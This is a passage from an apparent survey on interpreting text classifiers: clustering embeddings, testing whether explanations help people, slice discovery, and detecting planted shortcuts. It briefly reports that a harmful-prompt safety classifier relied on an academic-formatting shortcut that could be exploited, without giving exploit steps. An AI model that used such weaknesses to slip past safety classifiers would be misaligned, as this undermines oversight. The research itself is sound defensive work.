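| Method | What it looks for | Clusters per topic, new responses | Clusters, original researchers' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture model | overlapping groups, with a penalty for each extra one | 22–41 | 42 |
| HDBSCAN | dense regions, leaving stray points out | 6–17 | 5 |
| Spectral method | parts of a similarity network with few links between them | 4–23 | 4 |

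All three methods found more than two clusters in the same 2,150 responses, but their counts were 42, 5 and 4. These results are evidence against the old description, but they disagree too much to establish a new one. The counts also depended on the settings and the sample size. When HDBSCAN had to ignore clusters with fewer than 50 members, it found exactly two in the same responses. On random subsets of 750 responses, HDBSCAN found two or three clusters at its normal setting, while the mixture model found 16 to 18.

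The more convincing evidence does not involve embeddings. A language model, Claude Fable 5, read each response and recorded what it compared time to. Of the shared responses, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving, which was not even the second most common comparison. A separate instance of the model labelled 100 of these responses without seeing the list of labels, and its main comparison matched in 96 cases. The original researchers were right that the answers are concentrated, but the pattern is one dominant idea and many rare ones. (An answer could contain several comparisons, and much of the variety came from models that offered a menu of metaphors.)

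Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned the original paper's baseline. That paper treated a cosine similarity of 0.8 as a sign that answers had converged, and pointed out that answers to different prompts score far lower, with a median of about 0.11. But answers to the same prompt share a subject and a style even when their ideas differ. For such pairs the median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains under the stricter comparison. A similar mistake with a classifier would be to show that two film reviews in a cluster are more alike than a film review and a tax form.

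### Telling real clusters from decoys

A 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, was more favourable to clustering. Its author collected nearly 25 million token embeddings from layer 20, sorted them into 64 clusters with k-means, and kept splitting each cluster in two until there were 2,048. In each of 500 trials, a second language model was given two sets of 20 text snippets, one from a single cluster and one from 20 different clusters, and had to pick the set from the single cluster. It was right about 97% of the time, compared with 79% when the sets came from the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and 50% expected from guessing.

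The gap may come from how the test chose the snippets. The real set always held the 20 best examples of its cluster or feature. With 64 clusters, each cluster had about 161,000 candidates, so the best 20 were the top 0.01%. The average SAE feature had about 39 candidates, so its best 20 were about half of everything that activated it, including many weak cases. A fairer test would draw the snippets at random from all members of a cluster or feature.

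Even a fair version of the test would not show that the clusters are separate. If we cut the evenly filled line of reviews into 64 pieces, the 20 reviews nearest the middle of one piece would be almost identical in tone, and a judge could easily tell them from 20 reviews scattered along the line. The test measures whether neighbouring embeddings have something in common, which is useful to know but is also true of the line. Some of the splits in Qwen look arbitrary. When the procedure divided a cluster of verbs in two, "is", "was", "are" and "be" appeared in both halves.

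The author also tested whether the clusters affect the output, by replacing the last token's embedding with one that pointed towards a cluster's centre. After "import java", the model continued as if it had read "org", a different start to a line of computer code. In the middle of a sentence, it behaved as if the sentence had just ended. Both effects fit the contents of the clusters, but the author chose these two examples and gives no success rate or comparison with other directions. The author lists different random seeds and models with random weights among the tests still to do.

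### When the last layer repeats the labels

Clusters in the last layer of a fine-tuned classifier often match the labels, but this may be little more informative about how the model does the task than its accuracy is. The logits are weighted sums of the pooled vector's entries, so if a classifier with two labels is right 95% of the time, 95% of the texts must lie on the correct side of a flat boundary in its last layer. When fine-tuning has pushed the two sides apart, k-means with K = 2 will find roughly the same boundary.

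The extreme case is neural collapse, which *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) documented in networks near the end of long training runs. According to *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), the last-layer embeddings of all examples with the same label shrink towards a single point, and the classifier in effect picks the label with the nearest point. Clustering these embeddings into one group per label would reproduce the classifier's decisions.

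Ordinary text classifiers probably don't go that far. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of training steps in BERT models trained on toxic comments and on natural language inference. But the argument about accuracy doesn't depend on collapse, because it follows from the linear output layer.

Smaller differences within a label can still be informative. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, trained an image classifier on ten kinds of object but merged them into five labels. The embeddings seemed to collapse into five groups, yet clustering the small variation within each group recovered the original ten kinds. A review classifier's embeddings might likewise separate praise for the acting from praise for the plot. These differences are real, but they can hardly affect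 the predicted label if they are tiny compared with the distance between labels.

It helps to compare each cluster with the predicted labels as well as the true ones. Suppose the classifier labelled every text in a last-layer cluster positive, and 95% of them are truly positive. The other 5% are just the classifier's errors. A cluster is more informative if it contains many errors of one kind, or appears several layers before the output.

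### Checking a cluster before believing it

A developer who finds a cluster that seems to mean "praise for the acting" may want to know whether the classifier really has such a group. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort, because a cluster that fails one may not need the rest.

1. Compare the result with a null model, which is what the same procedure produces when the supposed pattern is absent. To test whether clusters match labels, keep the clusters fixed, shuffle the labels among whole texts, and count the matches again. Shuffling among single tokens would ignore the fact that tokens from one text share a label. To test whether the groups are separate, generate points with the same overall spread but no groups, cluster them, and compare the silhouette scores. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026), which uses text to form groups with different employment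 patterns, recalculates its null for each number of groups from 2 to 10. The groups beat chance every time.
2. Repeat the clustering with several random seeds and values of K. Ward's method has no random start, so the developer should rerun it on random subsets of the texts instead. A cluster that appears only at K = 600 is a weak basis for a claim about the model. Rankings of methods are fragile too. In *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?*, the order of three similar text-based methods changed with the number of groups.
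3. Assign new texts to the existing clusters. If six tokens formed a positive cluster by chance, only about 55% of its new members will come from positive texts. The new tokens must come from reviews that played no part in the clustering, since other tokens from the old reviews would bring their labels with them.
4. Have somebody label the texts without seeing the embeddings or the clusters, then compare. People can find a theme in almost any list. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, sorted RoBERTa's starting vectors into 200 clusters and set aside 74 that held mostly symbols, word parts or single words. They named 67 others by inspection, and many are convincing, such as body parts and sports teams. But the words nearest the centre of "high register terms" are "esteem", "terrorism", "abortion", "commerce" and "significant". They then compared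 the clusters with ratings that people had given to words in earlier surveys, for example of how pleasant a word is. This is a better test, because the people who gave the ratings had never seen the clusters.
5. Change something and see whether the model responds as the cluster's name implies. One can start with the text. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, found that reordering the sentences of a text often moved it to another cluster, while deleting every "a" and "the" made little difference. If removing a website's footer moves reviews out of the "acting" cluster and removing the remarks about actors does not, the name is wrong. To find out whether the group affects the label, the developer then has to change the embedding itself, and compare the effect with that of moving it equally far towards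 other clusters with the same label.

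## Do explanations help people find errors and shortcuts?

A faithful explanation can still be useless to its reader, depending on the task. The reader may want to predict how a classifier will label a new text, decide whether to accept a label it has already given, or find a shortcut that nobody suspected.

Suppose the toy classifier labels "not good" negative and a tool highlights "not". A user may correctly predict that the classifier will label "not bad" negative too. The highlight helps less in deciding whether to accept the label, because anyone can see from the two words that the label is right. If the classifier also relies on an actor's name, the highlight won't show it, because the name isn't in this review.

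### Predicting the next label

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had 32 undergraduates predict the outputs of two neural classifiers. One labelled sentences from film reviews, and the other used census-style data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. In one test, the students studied 16 examples with the classifier's labels and predicted its labels for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the other test, they saw a case with its label and predicted the label of an edited version, first without an explanation of the original and then with one. Hase and Bansal balanced the cases so that students could not succeed just by giving the true label.

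Before seeing explanations, the students were right about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on the income data. The table shows how many percentage points the explanations added, with 95% margins of error:

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| A similar known example | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Step-by-step edits that change the label | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
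| All four together | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

No method clearly helped with text, but the margins of error are so wide that a gain of ten points is still possible for most of them. LIME helped with the income data. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test, similar examples helped with edited cases, by 9.5 points. Two of the 20 comparisons therefore showed clear gains, and chance alone would produce about one clear result.

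A correct explanation may not help people predict how a classifier will label an edited sentence. In one case, the classifier labelled a sentence about a "bittersweet" film positive, and Anchors gave "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for that label. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and could not help students predict the new label, which was negative. Across all the explanations, only 7 of 13 answers were correct.

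The students also rated how well each explanation showed the classifier's reasons, but their ratings did not predict whether they would get the answer right. LIME got the highest average rating for text, 4.8 out of 7, although its estimated gain was only one point. This matters for studies that only collect opinions. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake-review detection, the vast majority of participants disliked word highlighting, though a few valued it for quick reading. One wanted a short note next to the highlights saying why the words were relevant. That suggestion is useful to a designer, but people could like such notes without making better predictions.

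Some researchers replace the people in prediction tests with language models, which are faster and cheaper. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can predict a classifier's label without using the explanation. If the classifier is accurate, for example, a language model can predict its label for "not good" by classifying the phrase as negative itself.

### Deciding when to accept a label

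Explanations should ideally expose a classifier's mistakes to the people who use it to make decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with 1,626 crowd workers on beer reviews, book reviews and law-school admission questions. They chose cases where the classifier was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other, and paid participants for accuracy.

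On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the classifier 84%. People who saw the classifier's label and confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw LIME highlights were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant difference. Highlights a researcher picked by hand did not significantly improve on LIME's, so better attributions might not have helped.

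Explanations made people more likely to accept the classifier's label whether or not it was correct. At 84% accuracy, the classifier labels 42 of 50 reviews correctly and 8 incorrectly. If highlights raise people's accuracy by 2 points on the 42 and lower it by 10.5 points on the 8, their average accuracy stays the same. An unchanged average can therefore hide a harmful change if accepting a wrong label does more harm than accepting a correct one does good. On book reviews, however, highlights for the predicted label raised people's accuracy by 5% when the classifier was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes there were easy to spot.

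Explanations look more useful when the classifier is much better than the person. Bansal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on deceptive hotel reviews in which people alone were right 51% of the time, the classifier 87%, and people with its help 75%. The explanations brought people closer to the classifier's accuracy, but the classifier alone was still more accurate.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed data on deceptive reviews and found that LIME highlights raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points. Similar examples raised it by 8 points, and highlights on random words by 7. Most of the benefit therefore did not depend on highlighting the right words. One possible reason is that any highlighting makes people follow the classifier more often, which raises their accuracy when the classifier is far more accurate than they are. On Bansal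 and colleagues' sentiment tasks, the effects ranged from −2 to +1 points.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation cannot help an ideal decision-maker who already has the text and the predicted label:

best score with text, label and explanation = best score with text and label

The software calculates the explanation from the text and the label, so the explanation adds no information about the correct answer. It can only help people use information they would otherwise miss, and most people can already judge a review's sentiment well enough by reading it. But the proof assumes one fixed model, so it does not cover a developer who wants to know which of several possible models they have. Networks A and C, for example, can give the same text the same label but have different internal explanations.

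Another approach is to teach people where a model fails. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) had crowd workers answer questions about text passages with an AI's help. The workers first practised on selected examples, saw features of the similar examples around each one, and wrote down when to trust the AI. About half correctly identified where the AI made errors, and those workers' performance improved. They may have been the more careful workers, but a lesson about a group of texts does give people information they can't get from reading only the text they are judging.

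### Finding a shortcut without a warning

A developer looking for an unknown shortcut has a harder task, because the texts they inspect may not contain it. Eshuijs and colleagues found that planted actors' names had a significant effect even when they occurred in only 0.1% of the training reviews. If a name is equally rare in the reviews a developer inspects, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100 explanations is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%, so even a perfect attribution method would usually miss the shortcut.

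The best controlled evidence comes from images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, showed 200 people classifiers of dog breeds, some of which relied on a planted shortcut. They warned one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and not the other. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or none:

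- SmoothGrad, an attribution method that highlights parts of the image.
- TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept that the user has defined affects a label.
- The training images with the most influence on the prediction.

Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
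|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the faulty model, and only when warned. Explanations still helped somewhat without a warning, as SmoothGrad and TCAV both lowered the faulty model's median rating to 3, compared with 4 among people without explanations. Influential training images seem only to have made people more cautious, since people who saw them gave the sound model a 3 as well.

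Adebayo and colleagues also compared the explanations directly, using X-ray and dog classifiers. Attribution methods highlighted a visible tag when the model relied on it, but often also highlighted it in models that did not. None of the methods reliably revealed a model's use of background blur. TCAV gave fewer false alarms, but it can only test concepts that someone has thought of.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. The method compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut, which can show whether the explanations differ detectably. However, a developer usually has only one model and no shortcut-free version to compare it with.

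### Starting from the errors

Slice discovery starts with the classifier's mistakes instead of its explanations. It aims to find slices, or groups of examples with something in common, on which the classifier does badly. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of X-ray models that relied on chest drains, a treatment for collapsed lungs, and so missed the condition in patients without drains.

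The Domino method embeds each example with a model that places images or other data in the same space as text descriptions. It then looks for groups using the embeddings, true labels and predictions together, and picks a description whose embedding is close to the group. In 1,235 tests where the group was already known, Domino found it in 36%, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced its exact name in 35%. The tests used images and medical time series, not text.

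In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) applied slice discovery to a text classifier. They wanted each slice to contain examples that the model gets wrong for the same reason, by which they meant that the same training examples affect them in similar ways. An influence function estimates how the error on a test text would change if developers removed one training text and retrained the model. The researchers turned each text into a short vector, called an influence embedding, so that multiplying two vectors gives the influence of one text on the other, and then clustered the vectors with k-means.

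If we consider only the classifier's last layer, two texts tend to fall in the same slice when this product is large:

[(y − p) · (y′ − p′)] × (h · h′)

Here y is 1 for the true label and 0 for the others, p is the vector of predicted probabilities, and h is the last-layer embedding. If the model labels two business articles as world news with full confidence, y − p is +1 for business and −1 for world in both cases, so the first factor is 2. If the model labels one of them as science instead, the factor is 1. If it labels one correctly with full confidence, the factor is 0. The method therefore takes into account which classes the model confused, as well as the content of the articles.

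A BERT news classifier made 475 errors on 7,600 test articles. Nine of the 25 clusters had an accuracy of 10% or less. These nine held 452 articles, of which the model labelled only 3% correctly, so they contained over 90% of its errors. The formula makes this less surprising, and a simple table of true against predicted labels would also separate many of the errors. It matters more whether the articles in a cluster were misclassified for the same reason.

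One slice contained 45 business articles that the classifier classified as world news, such as a story about cocoa farmers in the Ivory Coast. Wang and colleagues suggest that the classifier may treat any text with a country's name as world news. Removing the names and rerunning the classifier would test this. Another slice contained 139 articles, mostly technology stories that the classifier classified as business, including one about Intel's profits. The classifier may be right about these articles despite the dataset's labels.

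Some groups of inputs with poor accuracy, known as slices, have no theme that a person can name. Eyuboglu and colleagues report that earlier methods often returned slices that matched no concept an expert would recognise. Wang and colleagues found that one low-accuracy slice for an image model mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks. The link became apparent only from the training images that had harmed accuracy the most. These all contained a clock hand, which looks rather like a snake.

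If the developer finds no such link, they can't tell from the group alone whether the model has learned something people have no word for or the clustering has split the texts arbitrarily. With ordinary embeddings, they could at least send new texts near the group to a person for review. Influence embeddings don't allow this, because calculating them requires the true label.

Wang and colleagues planted a shortcut in X-rays by adding a signal to every training image from one age group. Their method found a slice of errors in that group, and about 80% of the training images it identified as responsible contained the signal. This result is encouraging but ambiguous, because every training image with that label contained the signal, so the method may have selected the images for their label. Slice discovery also needs test examples on which the shortcut fails. If an actor's name goes with positive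 reviews in the test data too, relying on the name causes no errors there.

### A shortcut in a classifier of harmful prompts

In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic found a shortcut that held in several of their test sets as well as in the training data. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, they trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biology. Some classifiers used a language model's embeddings directly, and others used sparse autoencoder features, which performed about as well. The researchers describe the work as preliminary.

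When Bricken and colleagues looked at the features with the most weight, they found one for academic formatting that counted strongly towards "harmless", although formatting has nothing to do with whether a prompt is harmful. The cause was in the synthetic training data, which a language model had presumably written. In three of the synthetic datasets, the feature was active in 10% to 15% of prompts, most of them harmless. They confirmed that somebody could exploit this weakness, even in the classifier that did not use the features.

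Removing the feature and retraining lowered performance on most of the synthetic test sets but made little difference on prompts written by people. A developer who looked only at the synthetic results would have concluded the feature was worth keeping.

In this example, the weights are better suited than highlights to finding rare shortcuts because they cover every prompt at once, so the researchers did not need to come across the right prompt first. But the researchers were experts studying their own classifier, and no comparison group tried to find the problem without the features. Other developers might have overlooked the feature, or found the correlation just by reading the data.

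### Words or concepts?

Few studies have compared word-level and concept-level explanations on the same text classifiers. *Using Explainability Methods to Uncover Shortcuts in Language Models* (Marmello, 2025) applied LIME, SHAP, TCAV and sparse autoencoders to two fine-tuned RoBERTa models. One classified source code, and the other detected attacks in web traffic and did much worse on test data than in training. LIME and SHAP found keywords that could change the predictions, while the concept methods found groups of related tokens that contributed to a label. The shortcuts were not planted, so there was no full list of them to score the methods against.

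Which kind of explanation works better probably depends on the shortcut. Word attributions can find an actor's name because it is a single item. If a review classifier relied on British spelling, the evidence would be spread over "colour", "theatre" and hundreds of other words, each with a small score. A sparse autoencoder feature for British spelling would collect that evidence in one place, if the autoencoder had learned one.

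Concepts can also help before anyone trains a classifier. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched text collections for pairs of features that often occur together but have unrelated descriptions. Their measure, normalised pointwise mutual information, is

log[ p(i, j) / (p(i) · p(j)) ] / −log p(i, j)

where p is the share of texts with the features. It is 0 for independent features and 1 for features that always occur together. If one feature is in 2% of texts, another in 1%, and both together in 1%, the score is 0.85. The method recovered unusual combinations that the researchers had planted in ten texts among 990 others, such as Croatian with many emojis. A language model that read the same texts found them inconsistently when their order changed.

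Jiang and colleagues found that features for offensive language often occurred with features for race, gender and religion in a collection of internet comments. A toxicity classifier trained on those comments might learn to treat any mention of religion as toxic. Developers can use the correlation to decide what to test, but it doesn't show whether a particular classifier has learned this shortcut.

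In a small test of model auditing, Guo and colleagues checked whether sparse autoencoder features help a language model identify which of two other models had trained on toxic comments. Showing it five features raised its accuracy by 4 percentage points, and showing it one made no difference. The result may not apply to people.

### A trial with hidden shortcuts

The missing experiment would combine the strengths of these studies. Researchers would plant shortcuts in some text classifiers and leave others clean, so that they could count false alarms. They would then give all the classifiers to people who maintain such models for a living, without revealing which ones had shortcuts or what the shortcuts were. Some shortcuts should be single words, and others should involve a combination of words or a format. Some should also hold in the test data, so that they cause no visible errors.

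The researchers would randomly assign participants to get word highlights, a list of concepts, error slices or no explanation. Everyone, including the control group, should be able to read the data, inspect the errors and run their own texts through the classifier, as developers normally can. Another group should get random highlights, because these did well with deceptive reviews. To count as finding a shortcut, a participant would have to name it and submit edits that change the label as they predicted.

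Such a trial needs far more people than the five in SAEfarer's pilot. If 30% of developers would find a shortcut without explanations and 50% with them, each group needs about 93 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The main result would be the number of shortcuts found in a fixed time, rather than judgments of whether the explanations were helpful, which LACOAT's annotators gave. If random highlights worked as well as real ones, the benefit would probably come from reading the texts more closely. If concept lists helped only with shortcuts that involve many words, developers would have good reason to use them alongside word attributions.
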